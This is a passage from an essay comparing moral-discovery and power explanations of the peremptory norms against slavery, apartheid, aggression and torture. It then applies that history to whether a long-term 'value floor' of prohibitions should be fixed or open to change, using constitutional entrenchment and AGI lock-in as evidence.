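On this account, slavery was as wrong in 1700 as it is today. People gradually recognized this, and the law followed.

Natural-law writers held a version of this view. They derived the highest rules from reason, God or morality, so they thought the rules could not change. But Articles 53 and 64 of the Vienna Convention allow peremptory norms to change and new ones to emerge, and Tladi counts this among the main difficulties for natural-law theories. A natural lawyer can reply that the moral fact is fixed, while the legal norm begins when states accept it. Verdross is harder to place because he appealed to the ethics of the community, which can change or be mistaken.

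The philosopher Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends the discovery view with historical evidence. He argues that societies have converged on values that he calls liberal in a broad sense: the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. His examples include the decline of slavery, torture, official racism and the glorification of war. He finds it implausible that so many changes in one direction, over centuries and across the world, are a coincidence. He explains the end of slavery with "Because slavery was unjust". He accepts that bias, culture and genes shape most moral beliefs, and claims only that people can sometimes see past these influences.

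*The Arc of the Moral Universe* (Cohen, 1997) argues that the injustice of slavery helps explain why it ended. As Blake (2012) describes the argument in a review, slavery was unjust because it denied enslaved people material well-being, autonomy and dignity. They resisted it for the same reasons, which made it harder to maintain, and outsiders came to oppose it. This explanation does not require anyone to have a special faculty for perceiving moral facts.

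### Power

On the power account, peremptory norms reflect what dominant states or coalitions wanted. Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer, warned in a 1983 article that an oligarchy of states could impose its values on everyone else by claiming to speak for the "international community". B. S. Chimni, an Indian legal scholar, makes a related argument about custom, the usual source of peremptory norms. Tladi quotes his view that custom serves the "stability" of hegemony because it can develop quickly, which lets powerful states get the rules they need.

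Both arguments concern who makes the law, but neither fits the history of the Vienna Convention well. De Wet notes that socialist and newly independent states got Article 53 adopted although some Western governments were reluctant. Christian Tomuschat, a German international lawyer whom Tladi cites, thinks powerful states "have never been friends of *jus cogens*" because it could shift influence to international judges. But South Africa told a UN committee in 2011 that commentators had seen the concept used as a tool in hegemonic struggles. Both views could be right if powerful states dislike being bound by peremptory norms but find them useful against others.

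### What the list leaves out

The best-known feminist criticism of peremptory norms is *The Gender of Jus Cogens*, a 1993 article by Hilary Charlesworth and Christine Chinkin. They argued that these norms are presented as protecting everyone but mainly protect men, because men had decided which harms were serious enough to include. For example, the legal definition of torture requires an official's involvement, so the ban covers a prisoner beaten by police but usually not a woman beaten by her husband at home. Charlesworth and Chinkin wanted the law to give similar prominence to sexual equality, reproductive freedom, food, and freedom from violence.

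They also asked why the usual lists of peremptory norms included racial discrimination but not sex discrimination. Sellers (2022) returns to this question in *Jus Cogens Redux*. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Jus Cogens and the Lack of a Universal Gender Equality Norm* notes that Bruno Simma and Philip Alston thought any theory of human rights that singled out race but not gender might be flawed. In *The ICJ and jus cogens through the lens of feminist legal methods*, Krivenko (2017) found that the International Court of Justice was still unreceptive to feminist analysis.

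The omission fits the power account well, since nearly all the delegates at Vienna were men. It is also compatible with discovery, because Huemer expects some biases to outlast others. But it counts against treating the current list as a complete record of moral truth, since no difference between race and sex seems to justify voiding a treaty for racial subordination but not one for the subordination of women.

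Poorer countries got only part of what they wanted. The list of eight does not include a people's control of its natural resources, which many newly independent governments considered essential to real independence. It does include self-determination, which they also wanted and which the colonial powers had resisted for years. The list therefore looks more like the result of bargaining than of domination by one side.

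### Accounts in between

Several theories combine moral argument with an explanation of how states come to accept it.

In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle of norms. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments to adopt a norm. Once roughly a third of states have done so, a cascade begins, and other governments join largely to protect their reputation. Eventually people take the norm for granted. In this theory, a cascade also requires the support of states whose conduct is essential to the norm's purpose. This explains why the treaty banning nuclear weapons has almost stopped gaining members, although 39 percent of UN members have joined.

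Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they are safe and prosperous, and withdraw it when they feel threatened. The American use of torture after 11 September 2001 fits this theory. Britain's ban on the slave trade fits less well, because Parliament passed it during a long war with Napoleon. Huemer adds that the aristocrats of earlier centuries were rich and secure but seldom liberal. Safety and wealth probably make moral change easier, but they do not determine its direction.

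In *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009) explain the purpose of peremptory norms by comparing a state to a trustee, who holds power over other people's interests and must use it for their benefit. They take the idea from Kant, who argued that parents owe their children care because they brought them into the world without the children's consent. On their theory, a state must treat everyone under its power as a person capable of having rights, and it fails in this duty if it supports slavery.

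Under the fiduciary theory, every peremptory norm must serve the people and not officials, treat people even-handedly and protect their legitimate interests. Ordinary human rights pass these tests too, so a peremptory norm must also be indispensable either to people's basic and equal security or to the rule of law. On this basis, Criddle and Fox-Decent would add a ban on public corruption to the list of peremptory norms and remove the ban on piracy, because peremptory norms limit states and pirates are private criminals.

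The theory gives clear reasons for including or excluding a norm, which the official definition does not. It is less convincing on aggression. In a comment on their essay, the lawyer John Dehn objected that the comparison with a family supports limits on how a state governs its own people but is too strained when applied to outsiders, and the victims of an invasion are outsiders until the invader takes control. The theory also does not explain why states accepted a ban in one century and not another.

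Haque (2022), in *Peremptory Norms and Fundamental Values*, describes peremptory norms as a human creation whose function is to reflect and protect the international community's fundamental values. If so, lawyers have to argue about those values to understand the law. But a community can have bad values, so his account does not settle whether a change in the norms is an improvement.

### What each account predicts

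If changes in peremptory norms reflect moral discovery, some of a norm's promoters should act against their own interests because they think the practice it prohibits is wrong. Weaker groups should sometimes win with better arguments, and separate moral traditions should reach similar conclusions. The norm should outlast the governments that promoted it, and reversals should be rare, at least once people have considered the question freely.

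If power explains peremptory norms, we would expect their promoters to usually gain from them and the strong to prevail. Traditions would converge along the routes of empire, trade and aid. A norm would weaken when its sponsors lost power, and a new dominant power would be able to reverse it.

| | Slavery | Apartheid | Aggressive war | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did promoters bear a cost? | Yes, Britain above all | South Africa's neighbours did, but most states paid little | Partly, since the victors of 1945 mostly gave up conquest | Little, beyond giving up a method they already denied using |
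| Did the weak prevail over the strong? | Partly | Yes | Partly | In law, but often not in practice |
| Did separate traditions converge? | Yes, under British pressure | Yes, largely through the UN | Yes, largely through the League and the UN | Yes, largely through treaties and courts |
| Did the norm survive a shift of power? | Yes | Yes | So far | Not clearly tested |
| Has any state reversed it for everyone? | No | No | No | No |

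Britain's costs are the strongest evidence against a purely selfish explanation of the slave trade ban, but they do not show what convinced British voters. The historian Christopher Brown, who discussed his work with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argues that abolition was far from inevitable. In *Moral Capital*, he explains the rise of the British campaign partly by the American Revolution, which made Britons anxious to prove their moral standing. If the ban simply reflected moral discovery, we would also expect people to have acted soon after they recognized the wrong. But Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the same history, discusses people who were horrified by the slave trade yet did nothing about it.

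Enslaved people helped force abolition by rebelling. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, defeated several armies and founded Haiti in 1804. A large rising in Jamaica at the end of 1831 made the British Parliament more willing to abolish slavery two years later. These events support Cohen's argument, but Britain also used its navy to impose the ban on weaker states, so abolition is only mixed evidence that the weak prevailed.

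The ban on apartheid is the clearest case of weaker states succeeding. The governments that pressed for it had far less money and military force than South Africa's Western trading partners, which refused to join the 1973 convention. A supporter of the power account could answer that the newly independent states had a majority in the General Assembly, and that votes are a form of power. This is true, but the account can't be tested if whatever helped the winning side counts as power. Someone who measured power by wealth and weapons in 1960 would have predicted a different result.

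The history of aggressive war is the best evidence for the power account. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian E. H. Carr argued that peace is a special interest of dominant powers, which already have most of what they want. Britain, France and the United States promoted the ban on war after acquiring large empires or territories, and a rule against conquest helped them keep what they had. The rule also protected small states, which had even more reason to want it, and conquest did become rarer after 1945. Since the ban benefits both groups, we cannot infer much from it about which group was responsible.

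The campaign against torture is different again, because most of the campaigners were not states. Amnesty International began a worldwide campaign in 1972, and sympathetic governments then sponsored UN declarations and a treaty. These campaigners fit Finnemore and Sikkink's theory better than either simple account. Governments could easily join because hardly any had admitted to torturing people.

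### Is the convergence independent?

Agreement among societies is good evidence of moral discovery only if they reached their conclusions separately. If ten witnesses describe the same car, their agreement is much weaker evidence when nine of them heard about it from the tenth.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, objects that the coincidence Huemer wants to explain is much smaller once we account for the links among these moral changes. Societies influenced each other by example, negotiation and force, and nearly all governments endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through a single organization, the United Nations. Campaigns against slavery and racism shared arguments, as did campaigns for racial and sexual equality. Industrialization and the Second World War also affected many societies at once.

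Abolition in Tunis shows how hard it is to separate moral argument from foreign pressure. Its ruler, Ahmad Bey, abolished slavery in 1846, two years before France did so in its colonies. He relied on Islamic legal arguments, including doubts about whether traders had acquired their captives lawfully, but the British consul had also been urging him to act. The Islamic arguments were real, but nobody can say whether they would have led to abolition without the consul.

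Hopster thinks we can explain the history better without assuming independent moral facts. On his account, people try to treat like cases alike, and moral views change when previously excluded groups join the discussion. He also cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative to slavery, long after people had begun to dispute its morality.

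The history of apartheid supports Hopster's point about inclusion, since the UN's demands grew sharply after African states joined. But the same evidence is compatible with discovery, because others can learn from people who have lived under a practice and know things about it that they do not. Hopster's claim that interest groups, and not moral experts, drive change fits apartheid better than the other three bans. Most British abolitionists had never been enslaved, and much of the law against war came from lawyers and diplomats.

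### Would we believe in the ban anyway?

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to slavery, it goes like this:

1. We believe that slavery is wrong because our families, schools, laws and courts taught us so.
2. Those institutions adopted the ban because of historical events, such as British naval supremacy and later the growth of the United Nations.
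3. The same events would have happened, and we would hold the same belief, whether or not slavery were really wrong.
4. If we would hold a belief whether or not it were true, the fact that we hold it is no evidence that it is true.
5. So our belief that slavery is wrong is no evidence that it is wrong.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that our conviction that slavery is wrong does not prove that it is. It does not show that slavery is permissible, and any independent reason for the ban would remain.

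The third premise is the most doubtful. One reading of it is hard to make sense of, since many philosophers think slavery could not have been permissible while having the effects it actually had on people. The debunker can avoid this problem by claiming instead that the wrongness of slavery plays no part in explaining our belief that it is wrong.

Huemer replies that debunkers lack a good alternative explanation. He argues that evolution can explain liberal values only if they helped our ancestors have more children, in which case they should have appeared long before recorded history. They might have become useful only recently, but genes change too slowly for that to explain their rise. Support for racial segregation in the United States collapsed in the 1960s, but not because its supporters had fewer children. This is a good answer to a genetic explanation but not to Hopster's, which relies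 on social and economic change.

Cohen's argument is the better reply. If slavery had not denied people well-being, autonomy and dignity, enslaved people would not have resisted it as they did, and abolitionists would have had no cruelty to expose. The events in the second premise would have gone differently. Our belief that slavery is unjust therefore depends, at least partly, on the facts that make it unjust.

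A debunker could ask how we know that those facts make slavery unjust. Many slave owners knew that enslaved people suffered and thought it did not matter. Cohen's reply needs at least one moral assumption, that the suffering and subjection of enslaved people matter. That assumption seems modest, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that every part of the current list is correct.

Blake also points out that people can defend an injustice for a very long time by persuading themselves that it is just, so the end of slavery gives little reason to expect other unjust institutions to end. And after slavery ended in the United States, racial segregation restored many of its worst features. These are good reasons not to expect unjust institutions to end because of their injustice, but they don't rule out that slavery's injustice helped end it.

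### A selfish origin does not make a norm wrong

Even if Britain had suppressed the foreign slave trade only to protect its sugar planters from competition, the people its navy freed would have been just as free. We would judge whether the ban is right by how it affects the people it covers and whether anyone could justify the slave trade to them, not by whether it protected the planters' profits.

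The same applies to the ban on aggression. The victors of 1945 prosecuted German leaders while ignoring the Soviet Union's attack on Finland in 1939. This unfairness is a reason to apply the rule to everyone, but it does not weaken Finland's or Poland's reasons for wanting protection from invasion.

A norm's origins are still relevant in two ways. If states supported it because of threats or bribes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the norm is right. And if a narrow group chose which harms to ban, its members probably overlooked harms that mostly happened to others. Charlesworth and Chinkin's criticism is of this second kind, so it supports adding to the list of peremptory norms without giving a reason to doubt the ban on torture.

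### Four cases chosen because they succeeded

None of the four bans has been reversed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would not be studying them as peremptory norms if states had abandoned them.

Whether the survival of international bans is evidence of moral discovery depends on how we choose the bans. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of bans would last a century if they reflect discovery, but only 40 percent if they reflect power. If we picked four bans at random when states first adopted them, the chance that all four last would be sixteen times as high under discovery as under power (0.8⁴ compared with 0.4⁴). But if we pick four bans because they lasted, their survival is certain under both accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

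A fairer sample would include bans that failed:

- **Lending at interest.** In 1311–12 the Council of Vienne, a council of the Catholic Church, ordered towns to strike out laws that made borrowers pay interest. Church authorities thus treated the ban as one that local law could not override. Most Christians later abandoned it.
- **Selling spirits in Africa.** The Brussels Act of 1890, which states used to enforce the slave trade ban, also restricted the sale of spirits in much of Africa. No universal ban on alcohol followed.
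- **Sinking merchant ships without warning.** The main naval powers agreed in 1936 that submarines must first bring the crew and passengers to safety. Germany, Britain and the United States all broke this rule in the Second World War.

The submarine rule supports the power account, since states dropped it when it became inconvenient. The other two changes could support the discovery account, because people may have realized that lending at interest and selling alcohol are not always wrong. But we are judging these changes by our own values. Medieval theologians would have called the end of the ban on interest a moral decline. Hopster accepts that the apparent trend towards liberal values partly reflects a Western perspective and the choice of examples.

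The older bans have at least survived some changes of power. No later power revived the slave trade after Britain lost its naval supremacy. Western governments that had refused the Apartheid Convention accepted apartheid as a crime in 1998, after the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, had dissolved. When Islamic State openly defended the enslavement of Yazidi women in 2014, no government agreed with it. But France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, so a state can reverse even this kind of reform. The concept of a peremptory norm first appeared in a treaty in 1969, and the states that led the world then still have most of the military power.

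The four histories are hard to explain by either the interests of the strongest states or moral insight alone. The main evidence against the first explanation is Britain's costs and the success of the campaign against apartheid, while the second leaves out how much depended on warships, votes and economic change. The best explanation combines the two, with people who suffered under a practice gaining enough power to make others listen. Philosophers can accept this explanation whether or not they believe in independent moral facts, so these cases do not settle whether such facts exist.

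## Should a limit on tolerable values for the long-term future be able to change?

People who disagree about morality can still make deals that each thinks will improve the world. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul thinks animals do not matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

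People with rival values might divide the resources of the distant future in a similar way. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a society that can settle other galaxies. Most of its members want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a minority want the greatest possible total well-being. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted. They would gain much less from dividing resources if both groups wanted as much of the universe as possible for incompatible purposes.

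Most people would presumably refuse some of these deals. For example, one party might want a galaxy to fill with people in permanent agony, and offer generous terms elsewhere in return. The deal might suit both parties, but the victims would have no say. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, although he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all views take part. He also notes that many people accept side constraints, which rule out certain acts whatever they get in return. A value floor would turn some of these constraints into shared prohibitions that no agreement about the future may override.

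Human rights and the eight peremptory norms are a natural first draft of the limit. Governments in every region already accept most of them, and people who follow them can still disagree about almost everything else. They also restrict what people do rather than what they believe, so someone who admired slavery could still claim a share of the future, provided they didn't use it to enslave anyone.

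The draft has obvious gaps. It protects only human beings, so it leaves out animals and any digital minds (conscious computer programs) that people may create. It also covers only some threats. In one of Forethought's examples, Alice threatens to mistreat animals, just because Bob cares about them, unless she is given resources.

### The case for letting the floor change

A permanent limit on tolerable values written by European governments in 1750 could have been both too permissive and too strict. It would have allowed the slave trade and probably torture, which courts in France and Austria still used. It might also have excluded people we would now include, such as atheists. John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), a famous defence of religious freedom, denied them toleration because he thought their promises could not be trusted.

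Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that our own society is probably making a similar mistake. By a moral catastrophe he means serious wrongdoing on a large scale for which many members of society share responsibility. His inductive argument runs as follows:

1. Almost every past society committed such wrongs, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were acting well.
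2. We are in much the same position. We can see how far our values have improved, but not how far they still have to go.
3. So we are probably committing such a wrong without knowing it.

Abolishing slavery and legal torture does not necessarily show that we have become better at finding our mistakes. As Williams points out, the Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they still crucified people and kept slaves.

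His disjunctive argument does not depend on history:

1. A society can go gravely wrong in many separate ways, for example about whose interests count, how harshly to punish, or what it owes to the poor and to future people.
2. Even if we are confident about each practice, our small doubts add up.
3. So at least one practice is probably gravely wrong.

Williams illustrates this with fifteen independent practices. If we are 95 percent confident that each is acceptable, the chance that all fifteen are acceptable is about 46 percent (0.95¹⁵), and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 54 percent.

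The figure depends heavily on whether the judgments are independent. If all fifteen were either right or wrong together, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 5 percent. If no two could be wrong at once, it would be 75 percent. Williams thinks his estimate is conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But we probably reached many of our moral views by similar reasoning, which lowers the figure.

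Williams also assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. A weaker version of his argument does not need this assumption, because someone who thinks that morality depends on what she would approve of after careful reflection can still be wrong about what she would approve of.

Some catastrophes on Williams's list would not be gaps in a value floor. For example, giving too little to the poor is a failure to help, which a list of prohibitions might not cover. The chance that today's floor omits a grave wrong is therefore lower than the chance that we are committing one, but it still seems far too high to justify making today's floor final.

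The main danger of lock-in is that it could make a mistake permanent, which would be worse than a long-lasting one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define global value lock-in as a point after which powerful actors hold only a much-reduced range of values and are very unlikely to adopt others. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make this feasible. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-run institution with fixed goals, the institution could pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They are less sure that its goals would never drift, because they cannot rule out every cause.

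Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean both an immortal ruler imposing its values on everyone and competition gradually favouring whichever values spread best. A badly written permanent limit on tolerable values could contribute to the first, while having no limit would leave people exposed to the second.

One way to avoid an early mistake is to wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar disasters and then takes its time to decide what to do with the universe. Forethought's essay gives a reason to doubt that this would produce agreement. Small differences in how people reflect could eventually lead them to very different views, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions can be far apart after a hundred miles.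 People might also reject the conclusions they reached.

Even the long reflection, the proposal that leaves the most questions open, would need some fixed limits. People cannot deliberate freely if one group can seize power or silence the others, so they would have to prevent both while leaving the rest open.

### The case for fixing it

Later generations may have worse values than ours. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because industrial societies that held them did better economically. If so, support for those values could fade once human labour has no economic value. If the limit can change, a group that gained power could also rewrite it to suit itself.

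A fixed floor would block these changes, but it would also block improvements. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would help against a coup but do less against gradual drift, because people whose values had drifted would still be voting.

Fixed commitments can also reassure people who fear exclusion. A weak group will hesitate to accept a share of the future if stronger groups can later change the terms. Finnveden and colleagues cite this kind of commitment problem as one of three reasons rational parties might fight. A permanent ban on enslaving or exterminating anyone would make it safer for a weak group to agree.

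But it matters whom the promise reassures. In 1861 the US Congress, hoping to keep southern states in the Union, passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. Too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, since they might have been wrong. The amendment offered security to slave owners at the expense of enslaved people, who had no vote. This is a good reason to make protections for possible victims permanent, but not to promise anyone that no other groups will be protected later.

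The last argument for keeping the floor fixed is that lowering it could cause the worst losses. On many moral views, terrible suffering counts for more than a similar amount of happiness. Forethought warns that on such views, most of the future's value could be lost if people spent even a small fraction of its resources carrying out threats. If the floor prevented this, removing that protection even briefly could be disastrous.

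However, leaving a protection out of the limit could be just as bad as weakening one. If the limit had been set in 1750, its worst mistake would have been an omission. If digital minds can suffer and come to outnumber humans, leaving them out could do more harm than weakening a protection that humans already have.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The choice depends partly on how likely each error is and how much it would cost. All the numbers here are invented:

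- There is a 50 percent chance that today's floor omits a grave wrong. Leaving it out permanently would cost 100 units.
- If people can add to the floor, they have a 60 percent chance of correcting the omission.
- If people can lower the floor, there is a 10 percent chance that they will do so wrongly. This would also cost 100 units.
- If people can add to the floor, there is a 15 percent chance that they will add a harmful ban, at a cost of 40 units if it lasts. If they can also lower the floor, they will repeal half of such bans in time to avoid the cost.

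| Expected loss | Fixed | Can move both ways | Can only rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grave wrong stays off the list | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| People wrongly lower the floor | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A harmful ban lasts | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 33 | 26 |

On these numbers, a floor that can be raised or lowered is better than a fixed one. The fixed floor would be better if a wrongful lowering caused a loss of more than 270 units, or if people had less than a 26 percent chance of correcting an omission.

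The chance of correction could realistically be low. Past victims often helped to end their own mistreatment through protest, argument and rebellion, but Forethought points out that chickens cannot organize and that people could design digital minds never to complain. With a 20 percent chance of correction, the expected loss would be 53 units for the floor that can move both ways, 50 for the fixed one and 46 for the one that can only rise.

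The calculation also treats the whole future as a single period. Suppose instead that a movable floor has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly lowered each century. The chance of this happening at least once is about 10 percent over a thousand years and 63 percent over ten thousand. People could reverse many of these mistakes, as France did when it abolished colonial slavery again in 1848. But if the risk of an irreversible mistake stays constant, however small it is, one will almost certainly happen eventually, so over very long periods that risk has to keep falling.

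### When raising the floor does harm

Allowing only additions gives the best result in the table because it rules out wrongful lowering. But if a lasting harmful ban caused a loss of more than about 133 units, letting the floor move both ways would be better. With the other numbers unchanged, a loss of more than 200 units would make even the fixed floor better than one that can only rise.

Forethought notes that a majority could forbid things it does not especially value but a minority values highly. Suppose most people found it degrading to live in constant bliss without any ambitions, and banned it everywhere. If the minority who wanted to live that way were right about what makes life good, the ban could destroy most of the value of their share. The possibility of such bans would also make a floor less reassuring, because a minority could not know what the majority would forbid next.

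The United States made a smaller mistake of this kind in 1919, when it wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution. It repealed the ban in 1933, which a rule that allowed only additions would have prevented.

People may also disagree about whether a change raises the floor. Williams uses abortion to show that errors are possible in both directions. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, then by the time he wrote, the United States had allowed the equivalent of about a million murders a year for four decades. If they do not, a society that pressures women to continue accidental pregnancies may be wrongly disrupting many lives. Opponents of abortion would say a permanent ban raised the floor, while critics of the ban would say it removed a protection from women.

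A rule that allows only additions therefore works best for narrow prohibitions on conduct such as torture and enslavement, where people largely agree on what counts as moral improvement. It is much riskier for bans on ways of living that the people concerned have chosen.

### Where the legal analogy breaks down

The history of the four peremptory bans supports letting a limit on tolerable values change, but several of the conditions that allowed the bans to emerge might not last.

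States could object to what other states did, as India and the newly independent African states objected to South Africa's racial laws. Under a single world government, there would be no outside state to object.

New generations also replaced old ones. Longer lives could slow this down, and the effect might be large if the people in power never died. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives the example of Stalin copying his mind into a computer and filling the government and army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Designing the next generation might have a bigger effect, because parents or governments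 could then choose its values.

People could also break unjust laws. Forethought describes how a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and use the original to check that later versions had not drifted. It compares this to being able to ask the American founders what they meant. With such a system, the Dutch in eighteenth-century Suriname could have caught every runaway, and there might have been no free Saramaka to make a treaty with. Peremptory norms void agreements but often fail to stop the conduct they forbid. A limit enforced by AGI could be far more effective, which would increase both the benefits of a good limit and the harm from a bad one.

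Finally, some divisions of the future might be permanent, whereas treaties can end. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* considers the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. Their first owners could then keep them indefinitely, and the original division would strongly influence who owned what even after later trades or gifts.

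Suppose people divided the galaxies first and agreed on a ban on enslaving digital minds a thousand years later. By analogy with Article 64, the new ban would end any agreement that allowed such slavery, and the owners would have to free their slaves at once. But if nobody could reach or defeat an owner who refused, the ban wouldn't protect the minds in that owner's galaxies. Being able to strengthen the limit is much less useful after an irreversible division, which is a strong reason to delay the division until people have looked harder for wrongs the limit fails to ban.

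## What rules of change could such a limit have?

People who agree on a value floor also have to agree on how it may change, if at all. There are four main designs:

- Under a fixed floor, nobody may change anything.
- Under a raising-only floor, people may add or widen a prohibition but never narrow or remove one.
- Under a two-way floor, a very large majority may change it in either direction.
- Under an expiring floor, every prohibition lapses after a set term unless people renew it.

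The table shows roughly what each rule would have done if states had adopted it in 1750. The entries are inferences from the history, and they treat the American ban on alcohol as if it had been part of the floor.

| Design | Slave trade and apartheid | Force to stop persecution in Kosovo, 1999 | Alcohol ban of 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Lawful for ever | Lawful, like other wars | Never on the floor |
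| Raising only | Unlawful once enough states agree | No exception possible, whatever the support | Permanent |
| Two-way | Unlawful once enough states agree | No exception, because too few states want one | Repealed |
| Expiry after 19 years | Unlawful, but up for renewal every 19 years | States can demand an exception as the price of renewal | Lapses in 1938 unless renewed |

The fixed floor does badly here because it excludes any norm that emerges after its starting date. If states fixed it today, it would keep all eight peremptory norms but could never include ecocide.

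The two-way floor is closest to present law, at least as Johnston reads it. A written floor should specify whether a minority could also end a prohibition by withdrawing its acceptance, which is possible on Kleinlein's reading.

Letting prohibitions expire unless they are renewed is dangerous. If all eight peremptory norms had needed renewal by consensus when the UN General Assembly first tried to take note of the International Law Commission's conclusions, the minority that objected to listing self-determination could have ended the ban on slavery. Even if each renewal had a 99 percent chance of success, a ban would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred renewals without a gap (0.99¹⁰⁰).

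### Clauses that nobody may amend

National constitutions offer some evidence on fixed floors. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that affect the country's division into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. These principles include democracy and human dignity, which is the first of the basic rights (translation in Constitute Project, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, 1949).

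The drafters were thinking of the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Thomas Dehler, later the justice minister, wanted the clause to deny another dictator a "mask of legality", though he did not expect it to stop one. Article 146 also allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution, so the clause binds the legislature more firmly than it binds the people.

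Yaniv Roznai, a constitutional lawyer, examined 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015 for his book *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). About 17 percent of those adopted before 1945 contained an unamendable provision, compared with more than half of those adopted since 1989. But Roznai (2014) points out that most of these provisions are not themselves protected from amendment, so in practice legislators can amend the provision first and then change what it protected.

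Portugal's 1976 constitution, which followed a left-wing revolution, listed fifteen things that no amendment could change, including collective ownership of the main means of production. After the country joined the European Communities in 1986, its politicians found the list too restrictive. In 1989 they used an ordinary amendment to rewrite it, replacing collective ownership with a mixed economy. The change was sensible, but legislators could use the same method to remove a protection for human rights.

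A limit can also change while its wording stays the same. Roznai (2017) observes in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* that courts can alter a constitution more by interpreting it than legislators do by amending it. Leaving interpretation to independent judges does not remove this risk. In 2003, Bulgaria's Constitutional Court read the protected parts of the constitution so broadly that it blocked much of a reform of the judiciary itself.

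### How long do constitutions last?

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counted 792 new constitutions in independent states since 1789. By 2006, states had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The paper estimates that more than half of constitutions last less than twenty years. According to *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), the risk of a constitution ending peaks at age fifteen, at about 27 per 1,000 a year, and then falls steadily to about 20 per 1,000 at age fifty. Even if the risk stayed at that lower level, about 87 percent of fifty-year-old constitutions would be gone after another century.

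Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer. Elkins and colleagues explain that a leader obstructed by the constitution may amend it if that is easy, but may discard it if amending it is too hard. A new constitution usually changes much more than an amendment does. Across 92 features, the correlation between the old and new texts was 0.98 after a year of amendments but only 0.53 after a replacement.

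This suggests that a rigid floor could end up losing more than a flexible one, but the evidence is not settled. Tsebelis, a political scientist, notes that some recent studies find amendment rules make no difference, which he blames on poor methods. Rigidity may also not have this effect on a floor that an AGI-run institution enforces, because a leader might have no way to discard it. A rigid floor could then last, along with any mistakes in it.

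### Twenty years of protection for the slave trade

The American Constitution once protected a wrong, the import of slaves, from amendment. In August 1787 the committee that drafted it proposed that Congress should never be able to prohibit these imports. Another committee suggested ending this protection in 1800, and Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina persuaded the convention to extend it to 1808.

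In September the delegates agreed that three-quarters of the states could amend the Constitution. John Rutledge, also of South Carolina, objected that he "never could agree" to let states without slaves change the articles on slavery (quoted in Heritage Foundation, *Prohibition on Amendment*). The convention responded by exempting the slave trade clause from amendment until 1808.

Congress banned the trade as soon as it could, and the House of Representatives approved the ban 113 to 5. But South Carolina had reopened its ports to slave ships at the end of 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 people over the next four years. Nobody knows whether, without the clause, Congress would have acted sooner or South Carolina would have joined the union.

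The convention did not give the same protection to the clause that required states to return escaped slaves. The Heritage Foundation attributes this to the clause's broad support, which made protection seem unnecessary. The clause had no end date and stayed in force until the abolition of slavery in 1865, 57 years after the protection for the slave trade expired.

People have most reason to entrench what they expect to lose, so a ban on amending a clause is poor evidence that its content deserves protection. One inference from the two American clauses is that if people have to grant an exemption from the floor to secure an agreement, they should put the expiry date on the exemption rather than on the prohibition. This avoids the main danger of an expiring floor.

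### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote James Madison a letter arguing that all laws should expire, though he did not send it until the following January. Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, begins from the principle that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", a legal term for the right to use property without using it up. His argument runs as follows:

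1. A person's natural right to land ends at death, so nobody has a natural right to burden later owners with debts.
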